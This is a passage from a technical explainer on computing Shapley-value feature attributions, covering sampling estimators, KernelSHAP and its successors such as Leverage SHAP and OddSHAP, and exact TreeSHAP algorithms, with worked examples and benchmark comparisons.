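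Another method generates $d-1$ lists of $d$ numbers that are perpendicular to one another as vectors. Sorting a list produces an ordering, and sorting it with all its signs flipped produces the reverse ordering. This extends reversed pairs to blocks of $2(d-1)$ orderings. A third method uses Sobol sequences, which are designed to cover a space evenly.

They tested these methods on boosted tree models for six tabular datasets, using ten instances and 100 fixed background rows per dataset. Among the older methods, reversed pairs had the lowest error on every dataset, ahead of independent orderings, stratified sampling and the multilinear extension. The perpendicular method matched reversed pairs for small samples and had lower error on all six datasets for larger ones. Kernel herding did well with 8 or 10 features but had higher error than reversed pairs with 90 or 107. It is also slow, taking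 about four minutes to choose 1,000 orderings of 200 features. Sobol sequences had higher error than reversed pairs on four datasets.

### Error from the background rows

All of these methods reduce the error from sampling orderings. Marginal Shapley values have a second source of error if the background rows are themselves a sample from a larger population. Suppose we draw $B$ rows at random and use all of them in every pass. For $n$ independent orderings,

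$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\tau_i^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}$$

Here $\tau_i^2$ is the variance of the exact attribution across background rows, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance over orderings for a given set of rows, averaged over possible sets. The first term follows because a marginal Shapley value is the average of the attributions computed with each row as the baseline.

If a linear model gives half a point per thousand of income, and incomes have a standard deviation of 20 thousand, the income attribution has a standard deviation of 10 points across rows. With 100 rows, the standard error is 1 point, and sampling more orderings doesn't reduce it because every ordering gives the same attribution. If the orderings added a standard error of 0.3, as 50 pairs do in the loan example, the total would be 1.04. Ten times as many orderings would reduce it only to 1.00.

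The estimator can instead draw a new background row for every pass. In the linear example, 10,000 passes of this kind take about as much computation as 100 passes over 100 fixed rows, but the standard error falls from 1 point to 0.1. The attributions then add up to the prediction minus the average output for the rows drawn.

The first term does not apply when the background rows are the intended comparison and not a sample, for example when a bank compares an applicant with a fixed group of approved customers.

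### Reporting a confidence interval

To report an interval for a fixed background, calculate the standard deviation $s_i$ of a feature's estimates across $K$ independent units and use

$$\hat\phi_i\pm1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt K}$$

The independent unit for calculating the standard error is the pair for reversed orderings and the whole block for perpendicular lists. Treating the 100 orderings in 50 pairs as independent would give income a standard error of 0.67, more than twice the correct 0.30. In the two-out-of-three example, the same mistake would make the interval too narrow. A full report for income might read "26.0 ± 0.6 points, 95% interval, 50 reversed pairs, 100 fixed background rows".

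To include the background error, we can repeat the whole calculation, say ten times, with an independently drawn set of background rows and new orderings each time. The standard deviation of the ten results, divided by $\sqrt{10}$, is the standard error of their average and includes the error from both the rows and the orderings. With only ten results, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval should be 2.26 instead of 1.96.

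The permutation explainer in the Python library shap uses reversed pairs. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* notebook describes it as the default for tables when the model type has no special method and there are too many features for exact computation. According to the SHAP documentation, the older `shap_values` method runs ten forward-and-reverse cycles by default, each with $2(d+1)$ evaluations on every background row. For 30 features and 100 rows, that is 62,000 model runs per instance, minus any the library can skip because a background value equals the instance's. In the loan example, ten cycles would give income a standard error of 0.67, the same as 100 independent orderings. `shap_values` can also return error bounds, but this option is off by default.

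The R function *permshap* reports standard errors and uses them as a stopping rule. By default, it computes exact values for up to eight features. For more features, it samples reversed pairs until the largest standard error is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions, or until it reaches an iteration limit. In the loan example that gap is 30 points, so sampling would stop after about 50 pairs. These standard errors measure only the error from sampling orderings, so they would be zero for the linear model above, even though the 100 background rows leave a standard error of 1 point.

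## KernelSHAP and other regression estimators

To fit its linear model, LIME removes features from the instance in many different combinations, records the complex model's output for each, and runs a weighted regression with one term per feature. In terms of coalitions, it minimises

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2+\Omega(\phi)$$

where $\pi(S)$ is larger for coalitions closer to the full instance and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations.

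The coefficients depend on the weights. If the weight in the loan example halves with each absent feature and there is no penalty, the regression gives 28 for income, −2 for debt and 9 for credit history, with an intercept of 32. These four numbers add up to 67, but the applicant's score is 70. Giving all eight coalitions the same weight produces the Banzhaf values, which are 25.25, −4.75 and 7.25.

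LIME's weights are a heuristic choice. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients become Shapley values if we drop the penalty and give each coalition of size $s$ the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

This is the Shapley kernel. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which means that the fit must match both exactly. Two constraints do the same job without infinite weights:

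$$\phi_0=v(\emptyset),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

In economics, Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau had already published an equivalent constrained least-squares formulation of the Shapley value in 1988. Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they came across it while preparing their paper. FastSHAP later used the same loss to train a neural network that predicts Shapley values.

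### Why these weights work

With three features, the kernel gives all six remaining coalitions the same weight, 1/3. At the best fit, we cannot reduce the error by moving credit from one feature to another. This means that the errors of the coalitions containing income have the same sum as the errors of those containing debt. Coalitions that contain both cancel out, which leaves

$$(20-\phi_I)+(25-\phi_I-\phi_A)=(-10-\phi_D)+(-5-\phi_D-\phi_A)$$

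where coalition values are measured from the base value of 40. Income's attribution is therefore 30 points higher than debt's. The same comparison puts it 18 points above credit history's. The three attributions must add up to 30, so income gets $(30+30+18)/3=26$, debt gets −4 and credit history gets 8.

For any number of features, the regression sets the difference between two attributions to a weighted average of what happens when one feature replaces the other:

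$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\Big]$$

Subtracting one feature's Shapley formula from another's gives the same expression. These differences and the total together determine every attribution, so the regression must return the Shapley values.

### Sampling the regression

The full regression needs all $2^d$ coalition values. KernelSHAP estimates it from a sample:

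1. Evaluate the empty and full coalitions.
2. Draw a coalition size with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$, then a random coalition of that size. This selects each coalition in proportion to its kernel weight.
3. Repeat until the budget $m$ runs out.
4. Fit the additive model by least squares under the two constraints. The sampling already reflects the kernel, so every draw gets equal weight.

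KernelSHAP uses each coalition value to help estimate every attribution. Lundberg and Lee compared it with the older sampling method on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of model evaluations, particularly with a lasso penalty. However, the older method sampled separately for each feature, which made it a weaker baseline than sampling whole orderings would have been.

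In a 2021 paper on improving KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee left open whether the sampled estimate is unbiased and how fast it converges. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, show that it is biased, because the sample may not determine a unique solution, for example when every draw is the same coalition. The bias matters little in practice and was negligible in their simulation with four features. They also prove that the error is approximately normal in large samples and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The error's variance depends on how far the coalition values lie from the best additive fit. If the game is additive, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions.

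Covert and Lee also proposed an unbiased version. One part of the regression solution depends only on which coalitions exist, so we can calculate it exactly and use the sample only to estimate the part that involves $v$. Musco and Witter (2024) report in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that Covert and Lee found this version less accurate than the original.

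The loan example shows why. For large $m$, the variance of income's estimated attribution is about $105/m$ with the original estimator and $195/m$ with the unbiased version. The first variance depends on how much the coalition values differ from the additive fit, and the second on the size of the values themselves. Sampling independent orderings gives a variance of $90/m$, since each ordering takes two new evaluations, so plain KernelSHAP has no advantage over it in this game.

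### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter improved the choice of coalitions using leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence its own fitted value. For a matrix $X$ with rows $x_S$, the score is

$$\ell_S=x_S\,(X^\top X)^{+}\,x_S^\top$$

where the superscript + denotes a pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists even when a matrix has no ordinary one. A row with a score of 1 is the only source of information about some combination of the coefficients, and a row that resembles many others has a score near 0. Sampling rows in proportion to their scores is a standard way to get a nearly optimal fit from few rows.

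Finding the scores normally means processing the entire matrix, which here has $2^d-2$ rows. Musco and Witter avoided this by deriving a formula. A coalition's row has a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each feature absent. Building the constraint on the total into the regression subtracts the row's average, $s/d$, from every entry, and the squared length of the result is $s(d-s)/d$. With these rows, the matrix $X^\top X$ simply multiplies every relevant direction by $(d-1)/d$. The leverage score is therefore

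$$\ell_S=\underbrace{\frac{d-1}{\binom ds s(d-s)}}_{\text{kernel weight}}\times\frac{d}{d-1}\times\frac{s(d-s)}{d}=\frac{1}{\binom ds}$$

There are $\binom ds$ coalitions of size $s$, so the leverage scores for each size sum to 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$ and then a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, KernelSHAP draws 26% of its coalitions from sizes 1 and 29 and only 1.7% from size 15, whereas Leverage SHAP draws 3.4% from each size. Leverage SHAP's regression weights each drawn coalition by $1/(s(d-s))$ to correct for sampling sizes uniformly.

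Musco and Witter prove that

$$m=O\!\left(d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

evaluations are enough to bring the weighted squared error of the fit within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum, with probability $1-\delta$. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this grows as $d\log d$. The guarantee also limits the error in the attributions:

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

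Here $\gamma$ is the squared error of the best additive fit divided by the variation that fit captures. It is zero for an additive game and about 0.31 for the loan example. In that example, $\varepsilon=0.1$ would limit the squared error of the estimated attributions to about 3% of the squared length of the attribution vector. A game dominated by interactions can have a much larger $\gamma$, which makes the bound much weaker. In the paper's experiments, errors also rose with $\gamma$.

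The Leverage SHAP paper compares the methods on boosted trees for eight datasets, with ten evaluations per feature. On data from NHANES, a US health survey, the median relative squared error was 0.038 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.0041 for the version in the shap library and 0.0023 for Leverage SHAP. Like Leverage SHAP, the library version uses paired sampling and avoids repeating coalitions, so most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP came from those two changes. Across the datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was roughly half that of the library version. The tested implementation fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, a variant the proof doesn't strictly cover.

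Leverage sampling has no such advantage in the known worst-case bounds for the unbiased version. Li and colleagues bound the number of evaluations needed to keep the length of the error vector below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, for games whose values stay within fixed limits. For both plain and leverage sampling, the bound is

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\log d}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

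Drawing sizes with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$, the geometric mean of the two distributions, removes the factor of $\log d$. Tyler Chen and colleagues, who introduced this distribution in 2025, also constructed a game in which it does worse than leverage sampling by a factor of $\sqrt d$. That game's values grow with the number of features, so the bound does not apply to it. These worst-case limits are for a different estimator and don't contradict the lower errors Musco and Witter measured for the regression version.

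### Why pairing works

Paired sampling helps because half of the information in a game has no bearing on its Shapley values. We can split any game into an odd part, which changes sign when we swap a coalition for its complement $S^c$, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

Every feature's Shapley value in the even part is zero, because the even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement. If feature $i$ raises the even part by 5 when it joins coalition $S$, it lowers it by 5 when it joins the complement of $S\cup\{i\}$, since adding $i$ to that coalition gives the complement of $S$. The two contributions have the same Shapley weight, so they cancel.

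In the loan example, the two parts look like this, with the odd part given for the first coalition in each pair:

| Pair | Values | Odd part | Fitted odd part | Even part | Fitted even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and D, A | 60, 35 | 12.5 | 11 | 47.5 | 55 |
| D and I, A | 30, 65 | −17.5 | −19 | 47.5 | 55 |
| A and I, D | 45, 56 | −5.5 | −7 | 50.5 | 55 |

The fitted columns come from the additive model with attributions 26, −4 and 8. An additive model's even part is constant, and here the constraints set it to 55, halfway between 40 and 70. The model misses the game's even part by 4.5 to 7.5 points but the odd part by only 1.5. When KernelSHAP draws coalitions individually, both errors affect the estimate. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that pairing splits the regression into two separate problems, one for each part, so errors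 in the even part no longer affect the attributions.

This table gives the large-sample variance of income's attribution, multiplied by the number of evaluations:

| Method | Individual draws | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Orderings | 90 | 18 |
| KernelSHAP | 105 | 9 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 195 | 129 |

KernelSHAP is slightly less efficient than sampling orderings without pairing, and twice as efficient with it. Mayer and Wüthrich also found paired KernelSHAP more efficient per evaluation in a ten-feature simulation. But if the model ignores a feature, such as an applicant's phone number, every ordering gives it exactly zero, while the sampled regression can give it a small non-zero attribution. More generally, if a group of features has at most pairwise interactions, and none with features outside the group, one pair of orderings gives the exact values for the whole group. In Mayer and Wüthrich's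 example, the exact value for a feature in such a group was −0.815, and paired KernelSHAP still gave −0.859 after 100 draws.

For a fixed number of evaluations, pairing can increase KernelSHAP's variance. In the two-out-of-three game, each coalition's value determines its complement's, so pairing doubles the variance, just as it does for orderings. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the large-sample variance, but they compare $n$ coalitions with $n$ pairs, which take twice as many evaluations.

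### Adding interactions to the fit

KernelSHAP's sampling error comes from whatever the additive model fails to fit, so a more flexible model should reduce it. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add an interaction term for each chosen group of features, which applies only when the whole group is present. They then divide each term's coefficient equally among the features in its group, as in the proof of Shapley's theorem. They prove that this gives the exact Shapley values when the regression uses all coalitions, whichever interactions the analyst includes.

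They also found that with paired sampling, adding every pairwise interaction to the regression doesn't change KernelSHAP's attributions. The later odd-and-even analysis explains why and extends the result. With paired sampling, a fit that includes interactions up to any odd order gives the same Shapley values as one that also includes the next order.

The first useful addition is therefore interactions among three features. A full third-order fit has 4,525 coefficients for 30 features and 171,801 for 101 features, and it needs more evaluations than it has coefficients. In the PolySHAP experiments, third-order fits gave the lowest errors on several datasets with up to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a small selection of the interactions, and the improvement was modest.

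RegressionMSR, which Witter and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses trees instead of a polynomial. It fits a boosted ensemble $V$ to the sampled coalition values and computes the ensemble's exact Shapley values. It then estimates the Shapley values of whatever the ensemble missed and adds them:

$$\hat\phi(v)=\phi(V)+\hat\phi(v-V)$$

The second term uses maximum sample reuse, which is noisy when the coalition values are large, but $v-V$ is small if the trees fit well. Without this term, the errors in $V$ would bias the result no matter how large the budget is.

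OddSHAP, from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, combines the two approaches. It uses trees only to find the important interactions and then estimates their coefficients by regression:

1. Draw paired coalitions, with every size equally likely.
2. Fit boosted trees to their values.
3. Extract the largest interactions among odd numbers of features.
4. Fit the odd part of the game with these interactions and one term per feature, using about one coefficient for every ten evaluations.
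5. Compute the Shapley values of the fitted model.

The terms are functions of the form $\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$, which equal 1 if the coalition contains an even number of the features in $T$ and −1 otherwise. If $T$ has an odd number of members, swapping a coalition for its complement reverses the sign, so the term belongs entirely to the odd part. With coefficients $\beta_T$, the Shapley values are

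$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

In the loan example, income's own coefficient is −12.625 and the three-way coefficient is −1.125, which gives $25.25+0.75=26$. The pairwise terms aren't needed.

If the budget is below ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values without a correction. At 10,000 evaluations, its mean squared error was less than a sixth of Leverage SHAP's on every game in the main comparison. As more interactions were allowed, the error eventually rose again because the regression began to overfit.

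### Comparing the estimators

Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on eight games, explaining 30 predictions for each. Six games used boosted trees, four of them on tabular datasets and two on synthetic data with 60 features. The other two used DistilBERT, a language model that classified film reviews, and ViT16, an image classifier. The budget was roughly 100 evaluations per feature, ranging from about 74 on NHANES to about 115 on Estate. The table gives the mean squared errors for six of the games, with the number of features in brackets:

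| Estimator | DistilBERT (14) | Estate (15) | ViT16 (16) | Cancer (30) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻² | 4.7 × 10⁻² | 36 |
| Permutation sampling | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 |
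| PolySHAP, third order | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 |
| Factorial design | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |

On NHANES, OddSHAP's mean squared error was about a sixtieth of permutation sampling's. The variance of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the budget, so it would need roughly 60 times as many evaluations to match that error. The typical error in an attribution, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, was 0.059 for permutation sampling and 0.008 for OddSHAP.

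OddSHAP had the lowest error on NHANES, Crime and both synthetic games. RegressionMSR was more accurate than OddSHAP on DistilBERT and ViT16, as was third-order PolySHAP on Estate. The best method on Cancer was a factorial design, which evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that interactions involve at most four features. That assumption suited the tree models but not the neural networks, where the design had larger errors than permutation sampling. The number of evaluations the design needs also grows with $d^2$, which limits its use when there are many features.

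The results on tree models probably overstate how well RegressionMSR and OddSHAP perform in general. Fumagalli and colleagues point out in the PolySHAP paper that RegressionMSR has an advantage when the model being explained is also made of trees, and OddSHAP uses trees to choose its interactions. Tree models are convenient for testing because their exact Shapley values are available, but for the same reason they rarely need an estimator. On the two neural networks, OddSHAP's mean squared error was only about 40% to 60% below Leverage SHAP's. Those games had 14 and 16 features, few enough to evaluate every coalition, so the benchmark gives little evidence about neural networks with many features.

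Evaluating the model usually takes most of the time, but for a fast model the regression can become the bottleneck. OddSHAP adds interactions as the budget grows, so its regression time rises with the cube of $m$. Its developers recommend capping the number of interactions when the budget is large.

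## TreeSHAP: exact values for decision tree ensembles

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble without listing or sampling coalitions. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the algorithm. It computes Shapley values for each tree and adds them up, which additivity allows when the ensemble's output is a sum over trees. Its two versions use different value functions. The path-dependent version uses only information stored in the tree, and the interventional version uses background data.

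### How a tree values a coalition

Each node of a trained tree can store its cover, the number of training rows that reached it. To find $v(S)$, the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP starts at the top of the tree. At a node that tests a feature in $S$, it follows the branch that the instance takes. At a node that tests a feature outside $S$, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the node's cover. It sets $v(S)$ to the weighted average of the leaf values it reaches.

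Suppose a tree returns 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Half of the patients have a fever, half have a cough, and 80% of those with a fever also have a cough. The tree tests for a fever first and, if there is one, for a cough. We want to explain the prediction for a patient with both.

If we know neither feature, half the weight goes down the fever branch and 80% of that reaches the leaf worth 80, so the base value is $0.5\times0.8\times80=32$. If we know only about the fever, all the weight goes down the fever branch and 80% of it reaches the leaf, so the value is $0.8\times80=64$. If we know only about the cough, half the weight goes down the fever branch and all of it reaches the leaf, so the value is $0.5\times80=40$.

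| Value function | None | Fever only | Cough only | Both | Fever's attribution | Cough's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Path-dependent, fever tested first | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, cough tested first | 32 | 40 | 64 | 80 | 12 | 36 |

The path-dependent values are not consistently marginal or conditional. The cover at the cough test counts only patients with a fever, so the weights there depend on the fever, and the 64 is a conditional value. The fever test is higher in the tree, so its weights don't depend on the cough, and the 40 is a marginal value.

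Lundberg and colleagues describe the method as estimating conditional expectations. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) more cautiously calls it "a convenient approximation of the conditional distribution". The approximation is poor in this example, giving 40 when the conditional value is 64.

The last two rows of the table come from trees whose predictions agree for every patient. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge that the path-dependent version can explain equivalent trees differently, but say this version is still the most widely used because it is fast. An ensemble may average out some of the difference. If half of its trees test for fever first and half for cough, the attributions average 24 each. But trees tend to test the strongest predictor first, so one order will often be more common.

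Like marginal Shapley values, the values from path-dependent TreeSHAP are always zero for a feature that no tree splits on, however strongly it correlates with the other features.

### Following all coalitions at once

Let $T$ be the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in any tree, $D$ the greatest depth and $d$ the number of features. Computing each coalition's value separately takes time proportional to $TL2^d$ for one instance, or $TLd\,2^d$ if we recompute the values for each feature.

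TreeSHAP instead goes down each tree once and keeps track of all the coalitions together. Along the current path, it stores a list of the different features tested so far, with two numbers for each feature $j$:

- $z_j$ is the fraction of the weight that stays on the path when the feature is absent.
- $o_j$ is the same fraction when the feature is present. It is 1 if the instance passes all the path's tests on that feature and 0 otherwise.

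The Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so the algorithm also stores one total for each size. With $k$ features on the path, the total for size $s$ is

$$w_s=\frac{s!\,(k-s)!}{(k+1)!}\sum_{|S|=s}\ \prod_{j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\notin S}z_j$$

where $S$ ranges over subsets of those $k$ features. The factor in front is the Shapley weight for one more feature joining a coalition of size $s$.

A step called EXTEND adds a feature to the path. Each coalition of the earlier features now has two versions, one without the new feature and one with it. If the path has $k$ features after the addition, the new totals are

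$$w_s^{\text{new}}=z\,\frac{k-s}{k+1}\,w_s+o\,\frac{s}{k+1}\,w_{s-1}$$

where $z$ and $o$ belong to the new feature. This takes at most $D+1$ small calculations, although the number of coalitions has doubled.

UNWIND reverses EXTEND for any feature on the path, regardless of when it was added. If the feature's $o$ is 1, the total for the largest subset size came only from the previous total for the size below. UNWIND recovers that previous total first, subtracts its effect from the current total for the next size down, and repeats this for the smaller sizes. If $o$ is 0, UNWIND rescales each total.

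The algorithm needs UNWIND in two situations. If a path tests income twice, it removes the earlier entry for income, combines the two tests and adds income back, so that income remains a single player. At a leaf, it removes each feature in turn. The sum of the remaining totals, which we can call $W_i$, gives the leaf's contribution to the feature's Shapley value:

$$(o_i-z_i)\,W_i\times\text{leaf value}$$

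In the fever-first tree, only the leaf worth 80 contributes anything. Fever has $z=0.5$ and $o=1$, and cough has $z=0.8$ and $o=1$.

1. With no features on the path, the only total is 1.
2. Extending with fever gives 0.25 for size 0 and 0.5 for size 1.
3. Extending with cough gives about 0.133, 0.217 and 0.333 for sizes 0 to 2.
4. Unwinding fever leaves the totals for cough alone, 0.4 and 0.5. Fever's attribution is $(1-0.5)\times0.9\times80=36$.
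5. Unwinding cough from the full path instead leaves 0.25 and 0.5. Cough's attribution is $(1-0.8)\times0.75\times80=12$.

A feature that isn't on the path to a leaf is a dummy for that leaf, so the running time depends on the depth of the tree and not on the total number of features. Each leaf has at most $D$ features to unwind, and unwinding one takes about $D$ steps, so explaining one instance takes $O(TLD^2)$ time. With 1,000 full trees of depth 10, that is roughly 100 million steps. Lundberg and colleagues reported 0.08 seconds per explanation for a model with 1,000 trees of that depth and 100 features.

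### Saabas values and gain

An earlier, unpublished heuristic by Saabas follows the instance down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature just tested. In the fever-first tree, the average goes from 32 to 64 and then to 80, so fever gets 32 and cough gets 16. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, point out that this amounts to using a single order of the features, the one in which the tree tests them.

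The 2018 paper compares two trees to show what goes wrong. The symptoms are now independent, so a quarter of the patients have both. Tree A makes the same predictions as the fever-first tree, but it splits on cough in both branches. Tree B gives the same 80 points for both symptoms, plus 10 points for a cough. It splits on cough first, then on fever in both branches.

| Measure | Fever, tree A | Cough, tree A | Fever, tree B | Cough, tree B |
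|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas value | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in tree B, but its Saabas value falls from 40 to 25. Gain, a common measure of a feature's importance in a whole model, adds up how much the feature's splits reduce the training error, here the mean squared error. It has the same fault. The lower splits in these trees separate 80 or 90 from a much lower number, so the feature used last gets the most credit.

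Path-dependent SHAP values can also show this inconsistency when the symptoms are dependent, although Lundberg and colleagues present SHAP values as the solution to it. Suppose that half of the patients still have each symptom, but only 20% of those with one also have the other. The path-dependent attribution of cough then falls from 48 in tree A to 29 in tree B, while its marginal attribution rises from 36 to 41, as it should.

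This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which guarantees consistency for contributions in the game. Moving the cough test to the top changes the path-dependent game so that cough contributes less to every coalition. Someone comparing the two models would still make the same mistake with these values as with Saabas values.

### The interventional version

The interventional version uses the marginal value function, so its attributions depend only on the model's predictions and the background data. The layout of the tree has no effect. As explained earlier, a leaf's contribution for one background row depends on the sizes of two groups of features on its path. Let $p$ be the number that must be present because only the instance's values pass the tests, and $q$ the number that must be absent because only the row's values pass. (If neither value passes for some feature, no coalition reaches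 the leaf.)

A feature that must be present makes the difference only if it is the last of the $p$ to arrive and all $q$ of the others arrive later. A feature that must be absent stops the prediction from reaching the leaf if it is the first of the $q$ to arrive and all $p$ have already arrived. If the leaf's value is $V$, their contributions are

$$\frac{V}{p\binom{p+q}{p}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{V}{q\binom{p+q}{q}}$$

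In the original example, 40% of the background patients have neither symptom. When the explained patient is compared with one of them, fever and cough each get $80/2=40$. Another 10% have only a cough, and in comparisons with them fever gets all 80. The remaining patients have a fever, so fever gets 0. Fever's average attribution is $0.4\times40+0.1\times80=24$, which matches the marginal value in the table.

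The standard implementation, in the shap library, compares every instance with every background row. For $n$ instances and $B$ background rows, *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives the running time as $O(nBTLD)$, so doubling the background data doubles the time.

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, report that if the background dataset has more than 100 rows, the library silently uses only the first 100. If the rows are in date order, the comparison would be with only the oldest cases. Drawing a random sample of 100 rows first avoids this problem, but the values are exact only for the rows used, so the background error described earlier remains.

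### The 2019 evidence

*Explainable AI for Trees* presented both versions as a software tool called TreeExplainer and applied it to three medical datasets:

| Prediction | Data | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Death over 20 years of follow-up | 14,407 people | 79 |
| Progression to end-stage kidney disease within four years | 3,939 patients, 10,745 visits | 333 |
| Length of a hospital procedure | 147,000 procedures | 2,185 |

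Lundberg and colleagues estimated that model-agnostic methods would have needed almost 2 CPU days to explain the kidney predictions with low sampling error, and more than 3 CPU years to compute interaction values, which assign credit to pairs of features. Several processors could have finished the first computation overnight, so the second estimate is a much stronger case for an exact algorithm. Both estimates predate the more accurate regression estimators described above.

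The paper also compared eight explanation methods on 21 metrics, for three types of model. TreeExplainer performed best overall on the kidney data and on two synthetic datasets. This evidence is limited because TreeExplainer's developers designed all 21 metrics and only one of the datasets was real. Saabas values came closer to SHAP values as the number of trees grew, presumably because different trees tested the features in different orders.

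### Faster algorithms for path-dependent values

Later research on the path-dependent version mostly focused on removing one of the two factors of $D$. Version 1 of Jilei Yang's Fast TreeSHAP is faster by a constant factor. Version 2 does some of the work once per tree, which reduces the time to explain $n$ instances with one tree to $O(L2^DD+nLD)$. This helps when there are many instances and the trees are shallow, but it requires memory proportional to $L2^D$, and $2^D$ grows from 64 at depth 6 to over a million at depth 20.

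*Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that takes $O(nLD)$ time without that preparation (written $O(SLD)$ in the paper, where $S$ is the number of instances). The algorithm stores information about coalition sizes as a polynomial for each leaf. TreeSHAP unwinds every feature at every leaf, whereas Linear TreeSHAP adds the polynomials of all the leaves below a split and then extracts their attributions together. In single-core tests on two datasets, with trees of depth 2 to 18, it was faster than TreeSHAP and both variants of Fast TreeSHAP in every case.

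Linear TreeSHAP can lose accuracy to rounding. It stores each polynomial as its values at several points, and converting these values into attributions can magnify small rounding errors. Li and colleagues measured errors up to $10^{15}$ times larger than those of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that the sum of the attributions differed from the total required by local accuracy by about $6\times10^{-14}$ with 10 leaves and by about 10 with 10,000 leaves. It is therefore worth checking that the attributions add up to the required total, because even a mathematically exact algorithm can return useless numbers.

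Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoids this problem by averaging over a feature's arrival time $t$, as in Owen's multilinear extension. A leaf's contribution to feature $i$'s attribution is then

$$V(o_i-z_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}\big[(1-t)z_j+t\,o_j\big]\,dt$$

where $j$ ranges over the other features on the path. For fever in the fever-first tree, this is $80\times0.5\times\int_0^1(0.8+0.2t)\,dt=36$.

The expression inside the integral is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at a few points in time gives the integral exactly. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method for choosing the points and weights, needs half as many points as the path has different features, rounded up, so eight points are exact for up to 16 features. One of the test models, trained on images of clothing, had paths with as many as 48 features, but using more than eight points did not improve accuracy in practice.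 On deeper versions of that model, the original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu timed their method on 12 models built with XGBoost, a library for boosted trees. On an ordinary processor, it ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. For the largest clothing model, which had 10,000 trees, explaining 1,000 images took 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8.

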